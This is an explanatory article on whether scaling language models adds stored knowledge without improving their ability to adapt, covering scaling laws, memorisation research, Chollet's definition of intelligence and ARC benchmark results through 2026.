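# Does scaling language models add knowledge without adding the ability to adapt?

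## What do knowing more and adapting better mean in a language model?

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Developers build one by running an enormous amount of writing and code through a neural network and adjusting the network until its predictions improve. For years they have made these models more capable largely by making them bigger and training them on more data. Hardly anyone disputes that bigger models know more, but researchers disagree about whether they also get better at learning something unfamiliar from a short explanation or a handful of examples. Some think that increasing a model's size adds only facts and practised routines, while others think it also improves the ability to learn new things.

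In this debate, stored knowledge means the facts and learned routines that a model's weights hold after training, and adaptation means learning to do an unfamiliar task from little experience with it. Both are harder to measure than they sound, partly because of how developers train these models.

### Parameters, tokens and loss

A neural network is a long calculation, and its parameters, or weights, are the adjustable numbers in it. The largest models have trillions of them. Text enters the calculation as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the network takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters to make the token that did come next slightly more probable. Training repeats these steps over the whole body of text. People don't need to label the text,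 because it already contains the next token. A base model is one that has only been pretrained.

Loss measures how badly a model's predictions miss. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model is given the first three words, and its loss on the next word is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to "chocolate". A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30, and certainty gives zero. The model's loss on a test text is the average over all the text's tokens. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a loss of 0.69 is a perplexity of 2, which means that on average the model is as uncertain as someone calling a coin toss.

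A good predictor of text is also a good compressor of it, and a compressor does better the more regularities it finds in the text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that the varied techniques of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a very large corpus. Raschka, commenting the same day on a chart of loss figures that Pachocki had released, describes pretraining as the stage that gives a model knowledge, which later training lets the model access. The chart cannot settle whether pretraining provides intelligence or knowledge, because loss is an average over tokens, and a newly stored fact lowers it in the same way as a newly learned skill.

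### What a scaling law predicts

Scale means the number of parameters, the amount of training data and the computation used in pretraining. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to models that researchers have already trained, that relates scale to loss. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the most widely used form, which in simplified letters is

L = E + A/pᵃ + B/dᵇ

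Here p is the number of parameters, d is the amount of data, and the other letters are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. E is the loss that no model can remove, because some of what people write is unpredictable. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the data grow. With the data fixed, adding parameters lowers the loss towards E + B/dᵇ but never below it.

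Because the network runs on every training token, computation c is proportional to p times d. A developer with a fixed computation budget therefore has to choose between a larger model and more data, and does best by enlarging both together until shifting computation from one to the other would no longer lower the loss. At that point, the removable part of the loss, L − E, falls as a power law in computation, proportional to c raised to the power −ab/(a+b). *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) reports exponents between −0.07 and −0.35 from early work on images, language and audio. With exponents in that range, ten times the computation lowers the loss by about 15 to 55 percent.

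These curves have held over many orders of magnitude, though researchers have had to correct the details. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) concluded that parameters should grow much faster than data. "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" (2022) found that the two should grow at the same rate, so developers had been training their early large models on too little text.

A scaling law predicts a model's loss, not its particular abilities, and many arguments about scale go wrong when they infer abilities from loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably with falling loss on only 18 of them, or 39 percent. On the rest, performance got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, fluctuated or showed no trend. *Neural Neural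 Scaling Laws* (2026) attributes part of the difficulty to averaging loss across tokens, which hides what happens to individual tokens.

*Small-Scale Experiments* relies on a 2025 finding that when the pretraining data stay the same, models with equal loss tend to have equal capabilities, whatever their size or design. This is compatible with the seemingly opposite result above, because loss can largely determine what a model is able to do even if no one can predict what a given loss will bring.

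Some of the sudden jumps also come from how researchers score answers. On a task with five-digit answers, an answer might count only if every digit is right. If a model's accuracy on each digit rises from 50 to 90 percent, its score on the task then rises from about 3 to about 59 percent. The accuracy on each digit may have improved steadily while the published score jumped. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin describe a 2023 study in which apparent jumps in arithmetic by OpenAI's GPT models disappeared once the researchers switched to a measure that gave partial credit.

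### Pretraining, reinforcement learning and test-time compute

"Scaling" commonly refers to at least three ways of using more computation. A developer can do a larger pretraining run. The developer can also add reinforcement learning afterwards, in which the model attempts tasks, an automatic check or human judgement scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. This also changes the weights, but with a different goal from predicting text. Finally, anyone using the finished model can increase test-time compute, without changing the weights, by letting the model write out longer reasoning or attempt the same question many times. A reasoning model combines the last two, since developers use reinforcement learning to train it to reason at length before it answers.

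Only the first of these is scale in the strict sense, and the difference is large. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss does not depend on later reinforcement learning, so two models can have the same loss but entirely different later training. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, including their scores on an index that combines many tests into one measure of capability. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost identical losses, between 0.902 and 0.904, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss of 0.876 and scored 137.

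Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, credits much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning. That is probably right, but the comparison cannot separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of test-time compute (the computation a model uses while answering), because o1 and o3, unlike GPT-4o, are reasoning models. The research group Epoch AI notes that heavier reinforcement learning, more test-time compute and written-out reasoning all arrived within the same few months.

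The software around a model, called its harness, also makes scores harder to interpret. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Survey of Scaling in Large Language Model Reasoning* that a longer prompt, a search tool or a memory can raise a model's score simply by supplying a fact it lacked. Such a gain is little evidence of better reasoning.

A lower loss also doesn't prove that a model is larger. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis from the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted a trend to OpenAI's figures. Loss on a fixed set of the company's own code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Better methods and better data can produce such a drop, as can a larger model. According to Faisal, most of the models Anthropic released in 2026 took less computation to train than outsiders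 had assumed, because improvements in algorithms had outpaced the growth in computing power. Citing the models of 2026 as evidence of what scale does therefore requires first showing that scale caused their improvement.

### Memorising and generalising

Memorisation is storing information about particular training examples beyond what general patterns would predict. Generalisation is performing well on cases that were not in the training data. The standard test for generalisation is to train the model on part of the data and measure its loss on the rest. A model that had only memorised its training examples would do badly on this test.

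Held-out data usually come from the same source as the training data, or a similar one, so a model may predict them well without being able to generalise to a new kind of task. For example, low loss on unseen code shows that a model can predict more code, but not that it could learn a newly invented programming language.

On a twelve-hour clock, 9 plus 5 is 2. Researchers have trained small networks on sums of this kind, using a larger "clock", then examined their internal workings and found a general procedure for the addition instead of a list of answers. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) treats this as a real cognitive achievement, since the network has distilled an algorithm from specific examples. The algorithm works on sums the network never saw, but it is now as fixed as any memorised fact. It doesn't help the network with a different operation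 unless further training changes the weights.

A learned routine counts as stored knowledge even though it generalises. The clock network is plainly neither a lookup table nor a reasoner, though people sometimes argue as if a model must be one or the other.

A single model also memorises and generalises at the same time. English past tenses require both, because a rule covers "walked" and "jumped" but "went" has to be learned on its own. Nearly all capitals have to be memorised too, since nobody could deduce from other countries that Australia's capital is Canberra. During training, a model can lower its loss both by learning the rules that exist and by memorising the cases they don't cover. Evidence that a model has memorised a passage word for word therefore doesn't show how it handles everything else.

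### Crystallised and fluid intelligence

Psychologists make a similar distinction in people. Crystallised intelligence is accumulated knowledge and practised skill, such as vocabulary or long division. Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems for which past learning offers little direct help. The usual test is to find the missing shape in an abstract pattern. The distinction goes back to Raymond Cattell, and AI papers such as *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) still cite his papers of 1943 and 1963. François Chollet, a well-known critic of scaling, defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, which is close to fluid intelligence.

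*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* applies the terms "crystallised" and "fluid" directly to language models. The clock-arithmetic procedure counts as crystallised understanding, and whether models have fluid understanding is a separate question. In mid-2025 the paper judged that models usually had more trouble than people discovering a principle on the spot, but those models are now well over a year old.

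The analogy with human intelligence is useful but loose. A person can work something out using fluid intelligence and retain it as crystallised knowledge. A model with fixed weights keeps nothing after the conversation ends unless its harness saves notes. Fluid ability is also harder to test in a model. An examiner can be fairly confident that an adult has not spent years practising a particular style of shape puzzle, but a model's training corpus may contain thousands of them, in which case the test measures crystallised ability without anyone noticing. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin argue that researchers lack a good theory of what the mental faculties of an AI system would be, so a test that measures a faculty in humans may measure something else in a model.

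### Three questions for a model

Suppose someone puts these to a model:

1. What is the capital of Australia?
2. What is 47 + 38?
3. In an invented notation, 1 ◊ 4 = 6, 3 ◊ 2 = 8 and 5 ◊ 5 = 15. What is 2 ◊ 7?

A model can answer the first question from stored knowledge. It can also answer the second that way. It may remember "85" from seeing the same sum in training, or it may have learned a routine for adding. Asking for 4,738,216 + 2,951,847 helps to tell these apart, because that sum is unlikely to be in the training data. A correct answer of 7,690,063 suggests that the model used a routine (or a calculator in the harness). In neither case has the model adapted, because the routine existed before the question was asked.

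The third question looks different because its symbol has no settled meaning that would give the answer. The model has to infer from the examples that the rule is to double the first number and add the second, which gives 11. This is in-context learning, which means improving at a task from material in the prompt while the weights stay the same. The model still uses stored knowledge, because it must already know how to double and add.

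Yet the answer 11 is weaker evidence of adaptation than it seems. Puzzles that give an odd symbol a hidden arithmetic meaning are common on the internet, so a model may have learned many likely rules in training and check which one fits. Or this exact puzzle may have been in its training data. A wrong answer is also ambiguous, because the model might have found the rule and then made a mistake in the addition. Since the answer alone rarely shows how the model reached it, researchers have to vary the question, by swapping the symbols or choosing less familiar kinds of rules, and check whether the model still does well. Even then, they can make prior familiarity a less likely explanation but can't quite rule it out, because hardly anyone outside the company that built a model can search everything it trained on.

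### The strong claim and the weak claim

The sceptical view of scaling comes in two versions. On the strong claim, scale does not raise a model's ability to adapt at all. On the weak claim, scale does raise it, but much less than it raises stored knowledge. (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin also speak of a "weak" and a "strong" scaling hypothesis. They mean something else: that loss falls as a power law, and that new abilities emerge as it falls.)

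In principle, the strong claim is easy to test by giving base models that differ only in scale the same few examples of a task that is new to all of them, then checking whether the larger ones do better. A reliable gain that stored knowledge could not explain would refute the claim. If a commercial model from 2026 learned an unfamiliar task, that would refute the broader claim that language models cannot adapt. It would not be enough to refute the strong claim, because reinforcement learning, test-time compute and the harness may all have contributed.

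The weak claim is the more plausible of the two, but it is much harder to make precise because it compares growth in knowledge with growth in adaptation, and these have no common unit. Suppose a tenfold increase in scale raises a model's score from 30 to 60 percent on a test of facts and from 10 to 20 percent on a test of unfamiliar puzzles. Knowledge grew three times as much as adaptation in percentage points, but both scores doubled.

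## What is the argument that scale adds knowledge but not the ability to adapt?

The best-known version of the argument comes from François Chollet, who created Keras, a widely used library for building neural networks. It combines a definition of intelligence he published in 2019 with a claim he later added about how language models work. Someone can accept the definition and still think that scaling makes models better at learning.

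### Skill that a developer can buy

A chess program can beat every human player and still be unable to play draughts. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that developers can reach almost any level of skill at a known task by building the solution into the program, or by supplying so much training data that almost every test case closely resembles a training example. Either method raises the score without showing how the program would handle a different task.

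Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get similar practice at tasks they could not have known about in advance, the one that ends up more skilled is the more intelligent. He turns this into a formula. For systems that reach a chosen level of skill, it is, in slightly simplified notation,

I = average over tasks of [ ω · θ · Σ p(C) · GD / (P + E) ]

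Here θ is the level of skill required on a task, and ω is the value that whoever is measuring places on reaching it. C is a course of training. The sum runs over every course that would bring the system up to θ, and weights each by its probability, p(C). The fraction at the end does most of the work. Its three quantities all depend on the shortest program that would solve the task:

- **Priors (P)** are the share of that program's information that the system already holds before training starts.
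- **Experience (E)** is the relevant, new information that the system receives during training, as a share of the same total. Repeated examples add nothing for a learner that has already absorbed them.
- **Generalisation difficulty (GD)** is the share still missing after someone has taken into account both the starting system and the simplest program that would have done perfectly in training. (Chollet's wording describes the share that these "explain", but his formula measures what they leave unexplained.)

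He illustrates generalisation difficulty with points on a line. Suppose a learner knows that the label at −0.75 is "false" and the label at 0.15 is "true". A short rule that labels anything above zero "true" and everything else "false" fits both points. But the next point, −0.1, is also "true", so the rule fails. A longer program that stored both points and copied the label of the nearer one would have labelled it correctly. If the simplest rule that fits the practice cases also passes the test, generalisation difficulty is zero, and success on that task adds nothing to the intelligence score.

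Now take two systems that reach the same score on a task whose shortest solution is 1,000 bits long, and set ω and θ to 1. System A starts with 100 relevant bits and picks up 100 more in practice, which leaves 800 unexplained. Its intelligence on this task is 0.8 / (0.1 + 0.1) = 4. System B starts with 700 relevant bits and also picks up 100, which leaves 200. It gets 0.2 / (0.7 + 0.1) = 0.25. A test of skill would call them equal, but on Chollet's measure A is sixteen times as intelligent. If B had started with 100 bits and picked up 700 in practice, it would still have got 0.25, because the formula treats built-in knowledge and practice alike. (The three shares need not add up to one. They do here to keep the sums simple.)

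Nobody can calculate this for a real model, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for a task. The formula is more useful as a guide to designing tests. Chollet's test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), consists of puzzles on small coloured grids. The test-taker sees about three examples of an input grid and its output, then must produce the output for a new input. The only prior knowledge the puzzles require is what Chollet considers innate in people, such as a sense of objects, small numbers, simple geometry and the idea that some things pursue goals.

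The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) questions whether efficient learning covers everything people mean by "intelligence." Chollet offers his definition as one useful choice among several and doesn't insist that it covers every meaning. The question matters little here because the dispute about scale is over adaptation, whatever else intelligence includes.

Chollet's 2019 definition counts only relevant knowledge as priors, so knowing the capital of Australia hardly lowers a model's intelligence at grid puzzles. Chollet also doesn't count a learner's strategies for learning against it, because he considers those strategies to be its intelligence. So if pretraining makes a network better at learning from a few examples, it also makes the network more intelligent by this definition. He concedes in a footnote that the line between knowing things and knowing how to learn is partly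 subjective, since knowledge helps people acquire skills. The definition alone therefore doesn't show that scale fails to add intelligence. To show that, Chollet also needs a claim about what language models do.

### Language models as stores of programs

Chollet made that claim in June 2024, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him about scaling in the interview *Francois Chollet*. He called a language model an "interpolative memory". Interpolation means estimating a value between known ones, such as guessing the temperature at one o'clock from the temperatures at noon and two. In his account, training fits an enormous curve to the data, and the curve stores many small programs as well as facts. Given a question, the model retrieves a suitable program and puts the new values into it.

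Patel read out a question from a school mathematics test: if one-fifth of a class of 30 students are 12 years old, one-third are 13 and one-tenth are 11, how many are none of these ages? The answer is 11 students. A model that has stored the template "take several fractions of a total and subtract them" only has to fill in the numbers. Chollet was willing to call this reasoning, but he distinguished it from a harder ability he called program synthesis, which is building a new program from pieces of programs one already has.

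In Chollet's view, a larger model trained on more data holds more templates, so it can do more tasks. Its benchmark scores rise too, because a finite stock of reasoning patterns is enough to pass even tests designed to measure reasoning. But he draws the strong conclusion that, by his definition of intelligence, "you are not increasing the intelligence of the system one bit."

Patel asked why a model could not see everything in training. Chollet answered that no training set can cover what comes next, because the space of possible tasks is infinite and the world keeps changing. Many insects survive with behaviour that evolution has fixed in advance. If the human environment had been that predictable, he said, people would not have needed intelligence either.

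Patel also asked why a large enough model would not eventually learn a general method of learning. Chollet thought the type of model prevented it. Gradient descent, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, uses computation efficiently but needs many examples close to whatever the model has to handle, because the fitted curve is reliable only near those examples. With a direct search through possible programs, one or two examples may be enough to identify a program that generalises, but the number of candidates grows very quickly with their length. He wanted to combine the two methods, with a neural network suggesting which programs to try.

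He offered two pieces of evidence. Language models of the time failed at ARC, even though a few lines of Python would solve any one of its puzzles. They could also decode a Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, when the shift was three or five, but not nine. Small shifts are common in online examples, but a model that had the general procedure could decode any shift. In a talk that August, summarised in *Francois Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*, he added that apparent progress on such weaknesses came from superficial, brittle fixes.

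Some of his other answers to Patel fit badly with "not one bit". He agreed that larger models learn new patterns from fewer examples, because they have more reusable building blocks. He also agreed that models generalise to some degree, because their limited number of parameters forces them to compress what they store. But he added that both points hold only for new patterns that resemble the old ones. This position is narrower than "not one bit", and it depends heavily on how much a new pattern can resemble old ones before learning it no longer counts as adapting.

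### The case that prediction teaches a model to learn

Supporters of the scaling hypothesis start from the same training process but conclude that scale does add the ability to adapt. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the 2020 paper that introduced GPT-3, Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI described pretraining as an outer loop of learning, in which a model picks up a broad range of skills, and each prompt as an inner loop, in which it applies those skills to a specific task. They expected the inner loop to improve with scale, as loss does. The writer Gwern Branwen developed the idea the same year in his essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*.

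Suppose a web page explains the rules of a newly invented card game and then describes a hand. A model can't predict who wins from stored facts alone, so to predict the end of the page well, it has to pick up the rules from the start of the page. A large corpus contains many such passages, including textbook exercises, invented notations and code in an unfamiliar programmer's house style. Once a model has learned the common words, the grammar and the popular facts, these passages are among the places where it can still reduce its loss. Learning a separate method for each would use up a lot of parameters, whereas one procedure for working out a rule from context would help with all of them. Training therefore favours the general procedure.

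Branwen's argument is a good reason to expect some ability to learn from context, but a weaker reason to expect that ability to keep pace with scale. A larger network has room for more special cases, so unless the data grow too, it is under less pressure to find a general rule. The argument also doesn't establish how much of the remaining loss comes from passages that require learning from context. If most of it comes from rare names, dates and turns of phrase, then most of what extra scale adds will be knowledge. Branwen's reasoning is therefore consistent with the weak claim.

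The two sides also disagree about compression. Supporters of scaling expect a model that compresses varied data well to generalise well. In 2019 Chollet warned that the most compact account of the past throws away details that might matter later, as the points on the line show. By 2024 he had accepted that shorter programs tend to generalise better, and that compression is why language models generalise at all. But he still denied that compression would let them generalise far beyond their data.

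### Do people also rely on templates?

Patel's main objection was that Chollet held models to a standard that people don't meet. Schools teach algebra by drilling children for years on similar problems, not by showing them the axioms of set theory and waiting for them to derive it. When a child can solve any equation of a certain kind, people say the child has *learned* algebra. Patel complained that the same performance from a model counts as memorisation.

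Chollet conceded that what people learn in school is mostly memorisation, that someone who adds two numbers is running a stored program, and that reasoning needs memory to supply its building blocks. But he said that people can also go beyond their stored programs when none of them fits, and he did not think models could.

Patel then asked whether going beyond the stock really differs from recombining what is in it, since scientists mostly recombine existing ideas. He argued that limited space should push a model toward one program that serves many skills rather than a separate program for each, and then toward still more general programs, until it has something that deserves to be called fluid intelligence. He cited an earlier guest, Trenton Bricken, who suggested that intelligence may just be associative memory arranged in layers. On this view, Sherlock Holmes needs few clues because he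 has learned such high-level associations. Chollet replied that this was a matter of degree, and that a system with such a memory must also be able to search, sometimes quite deeply, through combinations of what it holds.

That reply suggests the two men disagree less than it seemed. Chollet defines program synthesis as making new programs from bits of old ones, so he too counts recombination as adaptation, provided the model does it while facing the new task. It should count, because 100 stored operations allow ten billion possible five-step sequences, and training would have covered only a tiny fraction of them. A model that reliably worked out arbitrary sequences from a few examples could not be looking them up. If it managed only the sequences that are common online, Chollet's description would be right.

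### How Chollet's position changed

In the 2024 interview, Chollet said he would change his mind if he saw enough cases of a model adapting on the fly to tasks that were truly new relative to its training data. He doubted that a language model would reach 80 percent on ARC within a year.

OpenAI's reasoning model o3 passed that mark six months later, in December 2024, and Chollet acknowledged it. In a statement that Willison (2024) reproduces, he credited o3 with "novel task adaptation ability never seen before in the GPT-family models" and said that everyone's intuitions about AI would need updating. OpenAI had trained o3 on ARC's public training puzzles, but Chollet did not dismiss the result for that reason. The better of o3's two runs used 172 times as much computation as the other. The 2019 formula does not penalize o3 for this, because it measures information and not computation, although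 Chollet had listed computation, time and energy as possible additions.

In January 2025 he wrote that the first ARC was the most basic test of fluid intelligence he could design. In his view, passing it showed that a system had some fluid intelligence and was doing more than repeating memorised skills, but showed little about how much fluid intelligence it had.

Chollet then narrowed his criticism from language models in general to pretraining. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* reports a talk in which he argued that enormous growth in model size, up to and including GPT-4.5, had little effect on ARC results. He said the advance came in 2024, when researchers turned to "test-time adaptation", in which a system modifies its own state while working on a problem. He counted both searching for programs and writing out chains of reasoning as test-time adaptation. This version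 of his view concerns only the scaling of pretraining, so a reasoning model's success does not contradict it.

Chollet had already taken this position in June 2024, so he did not invent it to save the theory. He told Patel then that the best language-model results on ARC depended on test-time training, in which the developer updates the model's weights on each puzzle's own examples, and that the same approach scored almost nothing without it. But he also called the missing component "the very hard and unobvious part". Patel reported that his more optimistic friends expected to add it within a couple of years, by using reinforcement learning to encourage reasoning that ended in correct answers. That is roughly how developers train reasoning models. The optimists were right about the method and the timing, though Chollet was right that something besides pretraining mattered.

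Progress again exceeded Chollet's expectations in 2026. When his organisation, ARC Prize, launched ARC-AGI-3, he still regarded handling new situations as a weakness of current models, according to Fast Company Middle East's *A top AI researcher explains the limitations of current models*. The test puts a player into simple games without instructions, and the player has to work out the rules and the goal. Chollet expected models to master it in about a year, depending on how directly developers targeted it. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, did so in September, after six months. In a Hacker News discussion started by the user intenex, another participant quotes Chollet as saying that progress had been about twice as fast as he anticipated and would surprise a lot of people. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that he also brought forward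 his forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which ARC Prize defines as a system that can acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person.

Before the launch, ARC Prize expected that even a model that could finish the games would need far more moves than a person to work them out. This prediction bears directly on the 2019 definition, and it failed. With a harness that preserved its earlier reasoning, Astra usually needed fewer moves than a person. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a post that Chollet reviewed, calls this "meaningful progress towards generalization". It does not call Astra AGI, because the games are closed, predictable worlds with fixed goals. Mike Knoop, who founded ARC Prize with Chollet, agreed that the evidence fell short of AGI, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

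### Sutskever and Karpathy

Two other prominent researchers made similar-sounding criticisms in interviews with Patel in late 2025. Neither of them holds the strong claim.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that models generalise dramatically worse than people. He compared two students: one practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. Sutskever thought models resembled the first, only more so. He also criticised developers for aiming reinforcement learning at tasks that look like the benchmarks, and doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would change things dramatically.

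Sutskever and Chollet disagree about where the human advantage comes from. Chollet gives a large role to innate knowledge of objects, space and number. Sutskever granted that evolution may explain why people see and move so well, but pointed out that people also learn mathematics and programming quickly, and evolution is unlikely to have prepared them for those. He took this as a sign that people have a better learning algorithm. Comparing models with people doesn't show whether larger models generalise better than smaller ones, because models could improve steadily with scale and still be far behind people.

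Andrej Karpathy, another founding member of OpenAI, said that pretraining gives a model knowledge and also builds the machinery for solving problems and learning from context. He wanted to remove much of the knowledge and keep the machinery, which he called the "cognitive core". He guessed that a core of about a billion parameters, a tiny fraction of the largest models, might eventually be enough. He thought models remember too well. They can fall back on memory, whereas people forget most of what they read and so have to look for patterns.

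Karpathy therefore accepts the mechanism behind the scaling hypothesis, since he thinks that predicting text teaches a model to learn. He objects that most of the model's capacity is spent memorizing poor-quality web pages. His view is close to the weak claim, but he adds that better data could produce the same ability in a much smaller model.

### Can retrieval explain every success?

In one respect, Chollet's account could help settle the argument, because it made definite predictions that could turn out wrong. It implied that models would fail on unfamiliar puzzles, even simple ones, and on ciphers with unusual shifts. When o3 did well on the puzzles, Chollet accepted that something had changed.

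Chollet's account was less convincing in other cases. Patel brought up a test in which Google gave Gemini 1.5 a grammar book and a dictionary for a language with fewer than 200 living speakers, and the model learned to translate it. Chollet assumed that the model had found the necessary template in its training data. It may have, but he could not name the template. Patel objected, "When they do deal with novelty, then you just call it interpolation." Chollet took failures on ARC as evidence that models don't synthesise programs, but he did not count success at an arguably harder task as evidence that they do.

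The same problem affects his reasonable condition that success on ARC should not count if a developer has trained the model on millions of similar puzzles. In principle, generalisation difficulty measures how similar is too similar, but nobody can calculate it, so people rely on judgement, and they tend to judge after they have seen the score.

The meaning of "program synthesis" has also broadened. In 2024 Chollet expected the solution to be an explicit search through discrete programs, guided by a neural network. He later counted written-out chains of reasoning as a form of program synthesis. Gary Marcus does something similar in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). He has campaigned for years for AI systems that represent the world in explicit symbols, and he called it "extraordinarily vindicating" that Astra took notes on the games in a compact symbolic shorthand. A supporter of scaling could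 read the same notes as evidence that a neural network learned to use symbols because they helped. Marcus acknowledges that the important question is how robust the ability is.

Supporters of the retrieval account can make it testable again by specifying in advance roughly what the model has stored, then predicting that performance will fall as tasks become less similar to it, even when the tasks get no harder. The cipher test has this form, since a shift of nine is no more complicated than a shift of three. If performance held up, "retrieval" would have to mean retrieving small pieces and assembling them to fit the task, which is what Chollet means by synthesis.

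### What each view predicts

The strong claim, the weak claim and the scaling hypothesis predict different results when researchers compare small and large base models.

| Test | Strong claim | Weak claim | Scaling hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give small and large base models the same few examples of an unfamiliar task | Larger models do no better, once any useful stored knowledge is taken into account | Larger models do better, but the gain is much smaller than on tests of facts | Larger models do clearly better, and keep improving with scale |
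| Make the task less like the training data without making it harder | The advantage of larger models disappears | The advantage shrinks | Much of the advantage remains |
| Add more examples to the prompt | Larger models get no more out of each example | They get slightly more | They get more, and need fewer examples to reach a given score |
| Put all the facts the task requires in the prompt | The small model catches up | It nearly catches up | It stays well behind |
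| Give small and large base models the same reinforcement learning and test-time compute | Both gain equally in adaptation | The larger model gains somewhat more | The larger model gains much more |

The comparison in the last row matters most for interpreting the results of 2026. Chollet later credited the gains in adaptation to the steps after pretraining. Patel's optimistic friends thought those steps worked *because* a large pretrained model provided rich material to build on. A score for one finished model is consistent with both views, so distinguishing them requires the comparison in that row.

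## How much can a model memorise, and when does it start to generalise?

If a larger model is mainly a larger store, as Chollet argued, researchers should be able to measure how much it holds. They have tried getting models to reproduce their training text, counting how many made-up facts models learn, and calculating how far a model can compress text it was trained on. Most of these experiments used models far smaller than today's, but they set a useful limit on how much a model of a given size could contain.

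### Reciting the training text

The most direct test of memorisation is to give a model the start of a passage from its training data and see whether it continues the passage word for word. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) called a passage extractable if the model reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly when it always chose the most probable token. They tested GPT-Neo models of 125 million to 6 billion parameters, all trained on the Pile, an 825-gigabyte public collection of text. Their sample of about 500,000 passages deliberately over-represented repeated text, so the trends are more informative than the absolute rates.

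Each tenfold increase in model size raised the share of extractable passages by 19 percentage points. Passages were also easier to extract when the corpus contained more copies of them or when the prompt was longer. The largest model completed 33 percent of passages after a prompt of 50 tokens and 65 percent after one of 450, so a model that fails to recite a passage may still have stored it.

Better guessing explains little of why larger models complete more passages from their training text. Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2 models, which had trained on different text. GPT-2 completed only about 6 percent of the passages, mostly number sequences and stock phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of comparable size completed 40 percent. Larger GPT-2 models also did barely better than smaller ones.

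Chen, Han and Miyao (2024), in *A Multi-Perspective Analysis of Memorization in Large Language Models*, also found that memorisation rose with size in Pythia models of 70 million to 12 billion parameters, although most of the training text remained unmemorised. They inferred that memorisation has a ceiling, because recitation increased more between 70 million and 2.8 billion parameters than between 2.8 billion and 12 billion. But the first range is a fortyfold increase in size and the second only about fourfold, so the same pattern would appear without a ceiling if recitation rose by a constant amount with each tenfold increase in size.

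### Counting invented facts

A model can also store a fact without storing any particular sentence that states it. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) invented millions of people and gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and gender. They wrote biographies stating these facts in varied wording. Since the facts were random, a model could learn them only by storing them.

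The amount of information in random facts is also easy to calculate. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, so picking one of 100 subjects takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. Each person's details come to 47.6 bits, not counting the name.

Allen-Zhu and Li trained models of 1 million to 500 million parameters and calculated from each model's loss on the facts how many bits it must have stored. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models stored about 2 bits per parameter, regardless of depth or width. With 100 appearances, they stored about 1 bit per parameter. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with a million parameters can store the facts about roughly 42,000 people, not counting their names.

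After further training, the models could answer questions about the people, so they had stored more than strings of words. But commercial models learn under worse conditions. When seven-eighths of the training text was useless, the models' capacity for useful facts that each appeared 100 times fell by a factor of 20. Putting a special marker in front of the useful text reduced the loss to a factor of two.

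### Subtracting what a model could have guessed

Ordinary text contains both information a model can predict from general patterns and information it has to store. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) use compression to separate the two. A model that assigns a text probability p can encode it in −log₂ p bits. They compare the number of bits the model under study needs for a passage with the number needed by a reference model, which stands for what general patterns would predict. If the reference model needs 100 bits and the model under study needs 60, the model under study has memorised 40 bits about the passage. If the model under study needs 100 bits or more, it has memorised nothing about the passage.

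To measure the most a model can memorise, researchers trained models on random tokens, which contain no general patterns. Each token came from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it carried 11 bits. The models memorised small datasets completely, but beyond a certain size, adding data no longer increased the total amount memorised. This maximum was about 3.6 bits per parameter in models of 100,000 to 20 million parameters. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra precision did not increase how much the models could memorise.

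### Why the estimates differ

Some limit is unavoidable, as a short proof in *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) shows. A model with W parameters of b bits each has at most 2^(bW) possible settings. There are V^K ways to assign one of V answers to each of K questions, and the model needs a different setting for each way. Therefore

bW ≥ K log₂ V

A model with 16-bit parameters can store at most 16 bits per parameter, however it is trained. Measured figures are well below that and vary with the model, the data and the training. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) measured 0.785 bits per parameter in small networks.

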